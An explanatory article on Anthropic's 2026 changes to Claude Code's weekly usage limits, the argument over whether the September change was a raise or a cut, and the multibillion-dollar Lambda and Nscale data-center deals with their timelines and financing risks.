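# Anthropic's September 2026 cut to Claude Code weekly limits and its $35 billion Lambda computing deal

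## What is Claude Code, and how do its usage limits work?

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models. In a coding agent, the AI model works on the software directly instead of only advising the person who writes it. Many users pay a fixed monthly fee to use Claude Code up to certain limits, including a weekly one. On September 14, 2026, Anthropic lowered the weekly limit by 17% from a temporary level in place since May. It had announced the cut on August 29, between two reported purchases of future computing power: $45 billion from Nscale on August 26 and $35 billion from Lambda on August 31. Both suppliers run data centers and rent out the computers in them.

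According to Anthropic's *Overview*, Claude Code reads and edits a program's files (its codebase) and runs commands. It works in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), code editors, a desop app and a browser. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who types "fix the authentication bug". Claude Code searches for the relevant files, reads several of them, makes matching edits across them and runs the program's tests. If asked, it also commits the change (saves it to the project's history). Anthropic's *Claude Code* page says that when a test fails, Claude Code reads the error, changes the code and reruns the tests until they pass.

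Each time the agent uses a tool, such as a file search or a test run, it sends the model another request with the results attached, so one typed sentence can set off a long string of requests. A coding agent therefore uses much more computing power than a chatbot. Anthropic warns company administrators that one debugging session can consume more than a day of chat does.

### Tokens, prices and megawatts

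A language model takes in and produces text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Anthropic measures use in tokens and also sells them directly. A customer whose own software calls the models through Anthropic's API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another) pays a published price per token, called the API price. In autumn 2026, the software vendor Runbear listed the API price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, as $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it produces.

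Each message uses more tokens as a conversation grows. Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* explains that every turn sends the model the whole conversation so far, the project's standing instructions, any files already read, and the new prompt. Suppose a session has grown to 100,000 tokens and the next answer takes 2,000. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the input costs 20 cents and the output 2 cents, even if the developer typed only one line. Anthropic caches recently processed text and charges a reduced rate to reuse it. According to Runbear, that rate is 10 cents per million tokens, which would cut the input cost from 20 cents to one. On a subscription the cache lasts an hour, so the first message after a longer break makes the model process the full history again.

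Usage also depends on the choice of model. In 2026, Anthropic's main coding models ranged from the small, cheap Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, the most capable. A turn with Opus costs several times as much as one with Sonnet. Running several agents at once also increases usage. Anthropic says an agent team, in which several copies of Claude Code share a job, uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the team's members run in planning mode.

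All of this is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Training is the earlier process of producing the model, in which computers adjust its internal numbers using vast amounts of data. Both need many specialized chips, and a chip cannot do both at once, so an AI company has to divide its computing power between serving current customers and building the next model.

Companies usually state the size of that computing power in megawatts, or millions of watts, because electricity supply and cooling limit how many chips a data center can run. A chip count alone is not very informative, since each generation of chips differs in speed and power use. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, from May 2026, lists more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, for one site. That is about 1.4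 kilowatts per chip, roughly what an electric heater uses, if the megawatt figure covers the whole site, including cooling and networking. Megawatts still do not translate directly into the number of answers users can get, since newer chips do more work with the same power.

They also don't show when the capacity is available. Contracted capacity is computing power that a supplier has agreed to provide, whether or not anyone has built it. Active capacity is installed, powered and running customers' work, so only active capacity can handle Claude Code requests now.

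### The plans in August 2026

A subscription replaces the price per token with a flat fee, which makes the subscriber's bill predictable. Anthropic's income is also predictable, but its costs are not, because two people who pay the same $20 may use very different amounts of inference. The usage limits cap how large that difference can get.

Individuals could choose between two paid plans, Pro and Max. In May 2026, Anthropic listed Pro at $20 a month, or $17 a month for those who paid a year in advance. Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* listed two Max tiers, at $100 and $200. Small and medium-sized organizations could buy the Team plan, which had standard and premium seats, each giving one named person access. Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* listed monthly prices that autumn of $25 for a standard seat and $125 for a premium one, with discounts for annual billing.

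Large organizations had two kinds of Enterprise plan. Under the older, seat-based plan, each seat came with a usage allowance, much as on the Team plan. Anthropic has stopped selling that plan, and existing customers move to the newer one when they renew, according to Anthropic's billing page. Under the newer, consumption-based plan, the seat fee covers only access, and Anthropic bills every token separately at the API price.

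| Plan | Monthly price | Use per five-hour session, relative to Pro | Weekly limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1x | Yes |
| Max, lower tier | $100 | 5x | Yes |
| Max, upper tier | $200 | 20x | Yes |
| Team, standard seat | $25 | 1.25x | Yes |
| Team, premium seat | $125 | 6.25x | Yes |
| Enterprise, seat-based | Existing contracts only | Depends on the seat | Yes |
| Enterprise, consumption-based | Seat fee plus API price | No included use | No |

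The last column shows which plans the September cut could affect. The August 29 announcement, which Reece (2026) reproduced, named Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise. The cut could not affect companies on the consumption-based plan, which had no weekly limit and charged the API price for every token.

The multiples in the table apply to a single session, not to the whole week. Subscribers later argued about this because Anthropic had sold the upper Max tier as "20x". At the end of October 2026, Anthropic renamed that tier Ultra and kept the price at $200. 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, reported its weekly usage as ten times Pro's.

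### The two limits

A Claude Code subscriber in August 2026 faced two caps at once, and every message counted against both.

The five-hour limit caps use within one session. According to Anthropic, a session starts with the subscriber's first message, and the allowance resets in full five hours later. Someone who sends a first message at 9:00 and uses up the allowance by 11:30 has to wait until 14:00 for the reset.

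The weekly limit caps use over seven days. It resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to the account, regardless of when the subscription started or when the user sends the first message of the week. Someone who reaches the limit two days after a reset has to wait five days for the next one.

Both limits measure usage rather than messages or hours. Usage depends on the length of the conversation, the size of attached files, the tools the agent calls, the model, and the effort level, a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer. Claude Code shares both limits with other products, so asking the Claude chatbot about a contract leaves less usage for Claude Code. The temporary increase of 2026 applied only to Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), and it is unclear how an increase for one product works within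 a shared limit.

Because the session and weekly caps apply at the same time, a subscriber can use up the weekly allowance while the current session still has plenty left. Anthropic does not publish how many full sessions fit into a week, but if the number were ten, each full session would use 10% of the weekly allowance.

1. A developer's week resets on Monday at 9:00. By Thursday night the developer has used the equivalent of nine and a half full sessions, or 95% of the week.
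2. On Friday at 10:00 the developer sends a message. A new five-hour session opens, with its whole allowance unused.
3. By 11:30 the developer has spent half of that session's allowance. Half a session is 5% of the week, so the weekly total reaches 100%.
4. Claude Code stops. The session is only half used, but the next reset that matters is the one on Monday at 9:00. At 15:00 the session limit resets, and it makes no difference.

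One burst of heavy activity, such as a job that launches many agents together, can use up the weekly allowance before the session resets, according to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026), a guide drawn from Anthropic's documentation.

The five-hour limit restricts short bursts of intense use, and the weekly limit restricts sustained use. A week contains 33 complete five-hour periods. If the weekly limit equals ten full sessions, a subscriber who ran agents around the clock would reach it in 50 hours, while someone who filled one session each working day would use half of it. Lowering the weekly limit therefore doesn't reduce how much a subscriber can do in a single session, but the heaviest users run out earlier in the week. Light users may never notice the change.

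A blocked subscriber can wait, move to a larger plan, or buy usage credits. Credits let work continue past the limit, and Anthropic bills it by the token at standard API prices. Working on credits may also use more tokens, because the cache lifetime drops from an hour to five minutes and the model then has to reprocess the history more often. Switching to a cheaper model doesn't help, because both caps apply across all models. It helps only against a separate kind of cap that covers a single model family; the August documentation mentioned one for Opus, and by November, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, Max subscribers had one for Fable.

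Since the renaming in the autumn, Ultra subscribers whose accounts Anthropic has verified have had no five-hour limit, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*. They still have a weekly limit.

### What subscribers can see

The `/usage` command in Claude Code shows subscribers bars for how much of their plan's limits they have used, along with activity statistics and a breakdown of what contributed to that usage. The settings page of the Claude apps has similar bars and shows the time of the next weekly reset, according to Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*.

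The breakdown covers the last 24 hours or the last seven days and shows what share of use came from particular add-ons and helper agents. It also flags habits that account for 10% or more of the total, such as very long conversations or returning after the cache has expired. Claude Code computes this approximate breakdown from the history on one machine, so it leaves out work on a second laptop or in the web chatbot. The same screen shows a dollar figure for the current session, which is meant for API customers and does not affect a subscriber's bill.

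Anthropic does not publish how many tokens its usage limits allow. The usage bars show only percentages, so a developer who has used 60% of the week's allowance knows that 40% is left, but not how many tokens that is or what they would cost at the API price. When Anthropic changes a limit, outsiders learn the ratio between the old limit and the new one, but have to estimate how many tokens each allows. Anthropic states on its help page that it may adjust the limits at its discretion to manage capacity and ensure fair access.

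### How the weekly limit began

At first, Claude Code subscribers had only the five-hour limit. On July 28, 2025, Anthropic emailed them that it would add a weekly limit on August 28. *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, a Hacker News post by the user thebestmoshe, reproduces the email. Anthropic wrote that Claude Code had grown at an unprecedented rate, that some customers were sharing accounts or reselling access, and that others ran it day and night, all of which strained the system for everyone else. It expected the new limit to affect fewer than 5% of users. In posts that Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic added that one customer on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage".

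Some developers on Hacker News were not reassured by the 5% figure. One pointed out that it meant one user in twenty, when companies announcing such changes usually promise to affect fewer than 1%. Others complained that they couldn't see how close they were to being cut off, which the usage bars now show.

Anthropic did not state the limit in tokens then either. It gave estimates of the hours a typical subscriber could expect in a week with the models of the day, Sonnet 4 and the more expensive Opus 4. Neowin set them out by plan:

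| Plan in 2025 | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, $20 | 40–80 | None listed |
| Max, $100 | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max, $200 | 240–480 | 24–40 |

A week has only 168 hours, so a subscriber could reach 240 to 480 only by running several copies of Claude Code in parallel and adding up their time. The top of most ranges is about twice the bottom because an hour on a small project with short conversations uses far less of the allowance than an hour on a large one. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* listed project size as a factor, along with settings such as auto-accept mode, in which the agent makes its edits without stopping for approval. The weekly allowance never rose in proportion to the session multiples. The $200 tier promised 20 times Pro's use per session but only six times its weekly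 hours of Sonnet 4. For Opus 4, it gave only 5 to 9 more hours a week than the lower Max tier, at twice the price.

None of these estimates describes what a subscriber had in August 2026. The hours were estimated for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and later models use up the allowance at different rates. Anthropic also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on May 6, 2026 and temporarily raised the weekly limit a week later. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, advised treating the old hours as an order of magnitude at most and noted that Anthropic had never updated the 5% estimate. Claude Code's users and their habits changed a good deal after that estimate, so the share of subscribers hitting the weekly limit when Anthropic cut it could have been well above 5%, or below it.

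## What did Anthropic change on September 14, 2026?

On September 14, Anthropic ended a temporary 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limit and replaced it with a permanent 25% increase. It had announced the change sixteen days earlier, on August 29, in two posts from ClaudeDevs, its developer account on X. In the first, it wrote that it was "permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%". In the second, it wrote that, compared with the limit at the time, "this works out to a 17% reduction in weekly limits on Claude Code". It also promised changes that would "make it feel like you're getting more from Claude" and give users more visibility and control, but did not describe them.

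Anthropic gave no reason in either post. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported that the company chose the new level after evaluating how much Claude Code capacity it could sustain. The change took effect on schedule, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %*, published two days later.

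The new limit applied to Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, the same plans that had received the temporary increase. Anthropic had excluded free accounts from that increase, so the change did not affect them.

Anthropic did not change the five-hour limit on September 14, according to MindStudio's *Claude Code's September Rate Limit Change Is a Cut*. Anthropic had doubled that limit on May 6, when it also stopped lowering the limits of Pro and Max subscribers at peak hours. The allowance for the Claude chatbot also stayed the same, according to King of Computer Media's *Anthropic officially announced a permanent 25% increase in Claude Code quotas* (2026).

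King of Computer Media also wrote that Anthropic would remove the separate weekly cap on its Fable model on September 14, but no other account of the announcement confirms this. According to MindStudio, auto mode's background checks no longer count toward usage. These checks decide whether the agent may take an action without asking the user. Auto mode had become the default for new Pro, Max and Team sessions in mid-August, so this change may have offset a little of the cut, but MindStudio gave no figure.

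### Why "up 25%" and "down 17%" are both correct

If the standard weekly limit before May 13 is set at 100, the temporary promotion raised it to 150, and the new standard is 125. Subscribers therefore kept half of the temporary increase. The new limit is 25% higher than the old standard and about 17% lower than the promotional level, so Anthropic could correctly describe the change as either a raise or a reduction.

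| Weekly limit | Level | Against the old standard | Against the promotional level | Full sessions per week (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard, before May 13 | 100 | – | −33% | 8 |
| Promotional level, May 13 to September 13 | 150 | +50% | – | 12 |
| New standard, from September 14 | 125 | +25% | −17% | 10 |

The last column is calculated from twelve full five-hour sessions a week at the promotional level, a number chosen only for illustration. Because the five-hour limit didn't change, each session allows as much use as it did in the summer, but fewer full sessions fit into a week.

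The effect of the cut depends on how much of the promotional allowance a subscriber used. Someone who used 60% of it each week now uses 72% of the new allowance, so their usage bar is fuller but they never reach the limit. The cut only stops work for people who were using more than five sixths of the promotional allowance, or about 83%. A developer who worked at a steady pace and reached the promotional limit just as the week ended would now run out after five days and 20 hours and wait 28 hours for the reset. Under the old standard, the wait would have been 56 hours.

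For people who use up the whole allowance, the change works much like a price rise. They pay the same fee for five sixths of the use, so each unit costs 20% more than in the summer, though 20% less than before May 13. Le Monde Informatique pointed out that this is not strictly a price increase, but a team that had planned around the temporary level and still has the same amount of work must use Claude Code more sparingly, accept more interruptions or buy extra capacity. The software blogger paddo (2026) went further in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, arguing that on a flat subscription the limit is the price. On this view, Anthropic changed its prices several times in 2026 without changing the monthly fee, for instance when it doubled the five-hour limit in May and raised the weekly limit a week later.

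### Four months of a temporary limit

Anthropic introduced the temporary increase on May 13. King of Computer Media described it as an attempt to win back users after a run of quality problems in the spring. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. From March 26, a bug repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, making it forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to make the model less wordy, which made its code worse. The company acknowledged all three problems on April 23 and reset every subscriber's usage as compensation.

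The timing is consistent with the faults having prompted the promotion, but King of Computer Media quoted no statement from Anthropic connecting the two. New computing power is at least as plausible a reason. When Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit a week earlier, it credited a capacity deal with SpaceX and other recent purchases.

The promotion was originally due to end on July 13, according to Vonk and to paddo, who quotes the original wording, "now through July 13". Anthropic then moved the end date four times. An early version of its help page, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, gives the first new date, July 19. Later versions, with "August" in the title instead of "July", give the next two. Anthropic made the last extension, to September 14, in the August 29 thread.

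| Last day of the promotion | Days added | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| July 13 | – | Vonk; wording quoted by paddo |
| July 19 | 6 | Anthropic help page, early version |
| August 19 | 31 | Anthropic help page, version of July 18 |
| August 31 | 12 | Anthropic help page, later version |
| September 13 | 13 | ClaudeDevs thread of August 29, in Reece |

Published accounts often get this sequence wrong. paddo leaves out August 19. King of Computer Media gives the planned length as one month, when it was two. Both King of Computer Media and Vonk count four extensions up to August 31, but that was the fourth end date, so there had been only three extensions. The August 29 announcement added the fourth, so Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* correctly counts four in total.

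The promotion lasted 124 days, twice the 62 days Anthropic had first planned. Subscribers usually learned of an extension only a day or two before the increase was due to end. The help page with the August 19 date is from July 18, one day before the deadline at the time. Vonk dates the next extension to August 18, also one day before the deadline. The August 29 thread came two days before the next deadline.

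One reason to work in such short steps, according to Vonk, is that a company has to honor a permanent limit even on its busiest day, while a temporary one only has to last until an end date the company chose. Temporary limits therefore suit a company that doesn't know how much computing power it will have. The drawback is that subscribers get used to the higher level. After sixteen weeks, paddo argued, users thought of 150 as their limit, so Anthropic could no longer simply let a promotion end, and whatever it did would feel like a cut. In paddo's view, the mistake was to keep extending the promotion, and the August wording followed from that.

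The cut was smaller than the one described on Anthropic's help page. In every surviving version of the page, Anthropic stated that weekly limits would return to their standard levels after the promotion's last day. If it had announced nothing on August 29, the limit would have fallen from 150 to 100 on September 1, a drop of a third. Instead, the limit stayed at 150 for thirteen more days and then fell to 125. But when Anthropic extended the promotion on August 18, it said it hoped to make the increase permanent, while warning that capacity might be tight, as Vonk reported.

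### The order of events

Anthropic announced the new limit during a run of very large purchases of computing power:

1. On August 25, Anthropic and Nscale signed contracts worth $45 billion. The press reported them the next day.
2. On August 29, Anthropic announced the new weekly limit.
3. On August 31, news came out of Anthropic's $35 billion deal with Lambda.
4. On September 14, the new limit took effect.

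News of the Lambda deal came two days after the limit announcement. Many accounts reverse the order, which makes it look as though Anthropic had disclosed $80 billion of purchases and then told subscribers to use less. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, relied on a source who spoke on Monday, August 31. Subscribers who read the ClaudeDevs thread on Saturday, August 29, could have known about only one of the two purchases, the Nscale deal.

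The date Anthropic and Lambda signed their deal is not publicly known. *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported on September 1 that the two companies had reached an agreement and placed the Nscale deal in the previous week, but gave no exact day for either. *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026), an AFP story published by eNCA, described the Nscale deal only as recent. Companies usually take weeks or months to negotiate contracts of this size, so Anthropic's management probably knew about the Lambda deal when it chose the new limit, and may already have signed it. The order of the news reports is therefore a poor guide to the order of Anthropic's decisions.

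### The dispute over the wording

Some readers had trouble telling whether they were getting more usage or less. Reece read the thread several times before concluding that it was bad news, and complained that Anthropic had announced the change "in the most convoluted way possible". According to paddo, commenters on Hacker News called the announcement "doublespeak" and "a straightforward lie".

The main complaint is about the baseline. The AI Downside's *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) argues that people plan their work around the usage bar they see, not a limit from before May. Anyone who first subscribed during the summer had never had the old limit, so the change was purely a loss for them. By opening with the 25%, Anthropic chose the comparison that flattered it. The AI Downside was also suspicious of the promise that users would "feel" they were getting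 more, since a company can create that feeling without providing more usage.

In Anthropic's defense, paddo replied that a lie requires a false statement and that the thread contains none. The first post mentions the 50% increase, so a careful reader could work out the reduction, and Anthropic did the calculation itself in the second. The AI Downside concedes that Anthropic had always called the promotion temporary and that the new standard is higher than the old one. Both writers drafted replacement announcements that begin with the end of the temporary increase and then mention the part that stays. paddo's version also gives the 17% figure and explains what a week would look like on each plan.

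The critics' strongest argument is that some people saw only the first post, since a post on X can spread without the rest of its thread. That post had 5.4 million views by September 4, according to paddo. Notebookcheck reported that users attached a Community Note, a correction that X displays under a post when enough contributors rate it helpful, warning that the change was a downgrade. "A cut presented as a raise" fairly describes the first post on its own, but it is less fair to the whole thread, because the 17% figure appeared in the next post.

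### Did Anthropic delete a first version?

A more serious accusation is that Anthropic added the 17% figure only after an earlier thread had drawn criticism. The accusation traces back to a report by the technology news site BleepingComputer. According to The AI Downside's summary of that report, Anthropic deleted its original thread and then posted a clarification that plainly stated the reduction. *Anthropic’s “increase” feels like a downgrade with better PR* (claudenews, 2026) also mentions a deleted thread and cites the same report. It is dated August 29, so BleepingComputer had probably published its report that day. MindStudio repeats the story without naming a source. These retellings therefore add little to the original report.

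paddo checked the thread on X. The first post was still there, with its Community Note, and the 17% was in the second post of the same thread, with the same timestamp. paddo concluded that Anthropic had never corrected anything. The check does not prove that, however. If Anthropic had deleted an earlier thread and then published a complete replacement, the replacement would look exactly like the thread paddo found.

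X encodes a post's publication time in the long number at the end of its web address. For the surviving post, which both Reece and Saini linked to, that time is 16:47 UTC on August 29. Saini's article, which already included the 17%, appeared 58 minutes later, at 17:45 UTC. If the surviving thread is a replacement, the original must have gone up before 16:47.

A screenshot or archived copy of an earlier thread would show whether the deletion happened. Without one, the only evidence for it is BleepingComputer's report, which paddo's check neither confirms nor rules out. Either way, Anthropic itself published the 17% figure on the day of the announcement, more than two weeks before the cut took effect.

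### What Anthropic did not disclose

Anthropic gave subscribers two percentages but, as Saini noted, published no token figures for the new allowances. It also did not update its hours-per-week estimates from 2025.

The missing figures also make the cut difficult to verify. A subscriber could run the same job before and after September 14 and compare how far the usage bar moved. A job that used 10% of the promotional allowance should use 12% of the new one, because 15 units are 10% of 150 and 12% of 125. But an agent may approach the same job differently each time and use a different number of tokens, so one job proves little. If Anthropic also changed the model, or how quickly a model uses up the allowance, a subscriber who saw the bar move faster could not tell whether that change or the lower limit was the cause.

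Anthropic also did not explain how firm a commitment "permanently" was, or say how many subscribers had been using more than five sixths of the promotional allowance. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the cut interrupted the work of a few very heavy users or a large share of paying customers.

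## What did Anthropic buy from Lambda and Nscale, and when will it be usable?

Anthropic bought six years' use of computers in two unfinished data centers. Neither site could handle Claude Code requests when the lower weekly limit took effect on September 14, 2026. The Texas site in the Lambda deal should get its first data hall (a room built to hold computers) in the third quarter of 2027. The West Virginia site in the Nscale deal should start between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028.

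Anthropic is renting chips in both deals. The supplier keeps them powered and cooled and replaces what breaks, while Anthropic runs its models on them. Lambda and Nscale are young cloud companies, often called neoclouds. They are much smaller than the established cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and have to raise most of the money for a new site after finding a customer for it.

### The Lambda deal

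Anthropic's deal with Lambda, a San Jose company, runs for six years, according to a source quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*. The $35 billion pays for a data center of roughly 350 megawatts in Nueces County, Texas, where Lambda will install Nvidia chips, according to Slashdot's summary of the first reports, *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner that now develops data centers, is building it on a campus called Beacon Point. All of this came from unnamed sources, and w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* reported that week that none of the companies had commented publicly.

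Nvidia's part in the deal is unusual. A chip maker normally sells its chips to the cloud company and leaves the building to others. Here, Nvidia reportedly holds the lease on the building. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보*, a Korean account of the Wall Street Journal's report, describes a sublease in which Lambda operates the data center that Nvidia has leased and Anthropic rents it from Lambda. The money then moves in this order:

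1. Anthropic pays Lambda $35 billion over six years for computing power.
2. Lambda pays Nvidia for the use of the site, and also needs Nvidia's chips to fill it.
3. Nvidia pays Hut 8 rent for the building and its power connection.

Lambda and Nvidia have not published their terms for the second step. The rent in the third step is easier to estimate because Hut 8 is a listed company and announced its lease in May. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) put the rent at $9.8 billion or more over 15 years, from a "high-investment-grade company" that Hut 8 declined to name. The later reports suggest that the tenant is Nvidia, and so does the design, because Hut 8 (2026) described a 352-megawatt "AI factory" built to Nvidia's reference plans. The Tech Capital had guessed from the secrecy that the tenant was Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

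The rent averages about $650 million a year, or $3.9 billion over six years, which is only 11% of what Anthropic will pay Lambda for the same period. (The true share is a little lower, because the rent starts below the average and rises by 3% a year.) The other 89% has to cover chips, electricity, staff and borrowing costs, plus any profit Lambda and Nvidia make.

Nvidia has committed to pay Hut 8 rent for 15 years, while Anthropic has committed to pay Lambda for six. The lease is "take-or-pay", according to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Signs $9.8 Billion, 15-Year AI Data Center Lease in Texas*, so Nvidia owes the rent even if the building is empty. If Anthropic leaves when its contract ends, somebody will have to find a new customer for the remaining nine years or so, and the chips will already be six years old.

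Nvidia probably accepted that risk because Lambda could not easily have signed such a lease alone. A builder borrows against its tenant's promise to pay, and a lender would have valued a $9.8 billion promise from Lambda far less than the same promise from Nvidia. At the time of the deal, Lambda was a private company trying to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion, 金融界 reported.

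### The charge of circular financing

Besides leasing the site and making the chips, Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. Slashdot filed the news under "circular-deals dept.," and Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal* notes that such overlaps have attracted attention as they become more common in the industry.

The objection is that Nvidia is helping to pay for its own sales. If it invests $1 billion in a cloud company that then spends the money on Nvidia chips, Nvidia can report $1 billion in revenue although no money has come in from outside. If it does this with enough customers, its sales figures will overstate the demand for computing power. Nvidia could also lose money in several ways at once if Anthropic needs less computing power than it ordered. It would sell fewer chips, its stakes in Anthropic and Lambda would lose value, and it would still owe Hut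 8 the rent.

Defenders of these deals can argue that Nvidia is removing a bottleneck. 金融界 describes the company as using its financial strength to widen access to computing infrastructure, which should increase demand for its chips. Carmakers also lend money to their customers, and those sales are still real. The sums involved are also evidence against the idea that the demand is invented. Lambda raised a little over $1.5 billion from all its investors in its November 2025 funding round, a small fraction of the $35 billion. Most of that $35 billion has to come from Anthropic, which gets its money from customers and from many investors besides Nvidia.

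That reply is convincing about demand, as long as Anthropic can pay, but much less convincing about the concentration of risk, because each additional role Nvidia takes on increases what it could lose.

### When the Texas site will be ready

Hut 8 has two leases at Beacon Point. The second covers another 352 megawatts for the same tenant and brings the total to 704, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease*. Hut 8 has given these dates for the campus:

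| Milestone at Beacon Point | Expected |
|---|---|
| Electricity reaches the campus | First quarter of 2027 |
| First data hall of the first phase | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Data halls of the second phase | Second quarter of 2028 |

Hut 8 said in its update on the second lease that both phases were under construction and the first data hall was still on schedule, The Tech Capital reported. The date for that hall was given in May and appears in Particle.news and daily.dev. Daily.dev also listed the aggressive construction timetable among the project's risks.

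The phase Lambda will use isn't public. The May lease and the size of the deal match the first phase, which would make July 2027 the earliest possible date, nine and a half months after the cut in the weekly limit. If Lambda is getting the second phase, Anthropic has to wait until spring 2028. Both dates are for the delivery of data halls, and Lambda still has to install, connect and test the chips before Anthropic can use them. The first hall will hold only part of the 352 megawatts.

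### The Nscale deal

Nscale is a London company that split off from a bitcoin-mining business in 2024. It has agreed to supply Anthropic with about 460 megawatts of computing capacity for six years at its Monarch campus in West Virginia. That is roughly the power 345,000 American homes draw, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). The computers will use Vera Rubin chips, the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and will go into the first of three buildings.

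The evidence for the Nscale deal is better than for Lambda's. Much like the Lambda deal, it was first reported through an unnamed source, and the supplier could not confirm the details. But Aker, a Norwegian company that owns a large stake in Nscale, had to inform its shareholders. Its regulatory notice confirmed a $45 billion contract without naming the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. On September 18, Nscale filed a Form S-1, the disclosure document a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Rijo (2026) reports in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* that Nscale named Anthropic in the filing as the customer in a series of agreements worth up to $44.6 billion.

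The $45 billion figure is therefore rounded, and it is a maximum. Anthropic filed its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that the prospectus sets out extensive commitments to Nscale.

Before Anthropic's deal, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March 2026 and withdrew over the summer, Stanciuc reported. Google also looked at the capacity and declined it after reviewing its own spending plans, according to a Semafor report that TechFeed summarized. Their refusals suggest that Anthropic needed the site more urgently, but don't show that the site was a bad one, since both companies own far more data centers than Anthropic does.

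Accounts of the starting date differ. In August, sources told CNBC that Anthropic would get access from the end of 2027, according to ITPro's *Reports*. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) reports from the S-1 that the campus should start operating somewhat later, in the first half of 2028, with up to 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) of power, and grow to about 8 gigawatts by 2031. Both dates could be right if the first building opens a few months before the rest of those 2 gigawatts, but a cautious planner at Anthropic would not count on the full 460 megawatts before mid-2028.

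### Nscale still has to find the money

Money is a bigger obstacle for Nscale than construction time. The full Monarch campus and its on-site power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents that Stanciuc cites. In the September filing, Nscale acknowledged that nobody had yet committed to finance the Anthropic project. In an amended filing on November 12, it said the campus would need at least another $30 billion, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

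Nscale is small next to these sums. It took in $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026 and lost $1.69 billion. Its debt grew from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion at the end of September.

Nscale has shown that it can borrow, but so far in much smaller amounts and mostly for other sites. On August 31, the day the Lambda news broke, Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion in loans with investment-grade ratings for sites in Texas and North Carolina. In September, investors agreed to provide a little over $3 billion more in convertible financing (loans that can turn into shares), $2 billion of it from Nvidia. Nscale also hopes to raise up to $3 billion by selling shares to the public. It can't spend all of this money in West Virginia, and even if it could, it would have less than a third of the $30 billion.

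Nscale's contract with Anthropic can end if Nscale misses certain milestones or then fails to meet strict standards for keeping the computers available, according to 李, in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Some of its large contracts also depend on financing arriving on time, as 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026) notes from the risk section of the filing. Like many companies of its kind, Nscale thus needs the Anthropic contract to persuade lenders to provide the financing it needs to keep that contract.

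A right to walk away would limit Anthropic's losses if the project failed, but Anthropic would still be 460 megawatts short in 2028, with every other AI company also looking for capacity. If Nscale does deliver, the risk moves to Anthropic. As Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic has to keep paying for the capacity even though its own customers can leave at any time.

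In April 2026, OpenAI withdrew from plans to develop sites with Nscale in Norway and Britain. Microsoft then took over the Norwegian site, and Google planned to replace OpenAI at the British one, according to 李. This is reassuring for Nscale's lenders, because the company quickly found new customers for unfinished capacity, but less so for its customers, because it shows how readily the parties change before a site opens.

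Nscale also depends on Nvidia, and more heavily than Lambda appears to from its reported lease alone. Nvidia owns more than 5% of Nscale, backs about $860 million of its lease obligations, rents computing power from it and sells it chips. But Nvidia has not promised Nscale priority, and Nscale warned in its filing that the newest chips could arrive late. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, the day of the amended filing. Investors expect Nvidia to make fewer deals without him, and according to Dina, The Information reported that Nscale's plans depend on Nvidia continuing to invest at its previous pace.

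### Contracted and active capacity at Nscale

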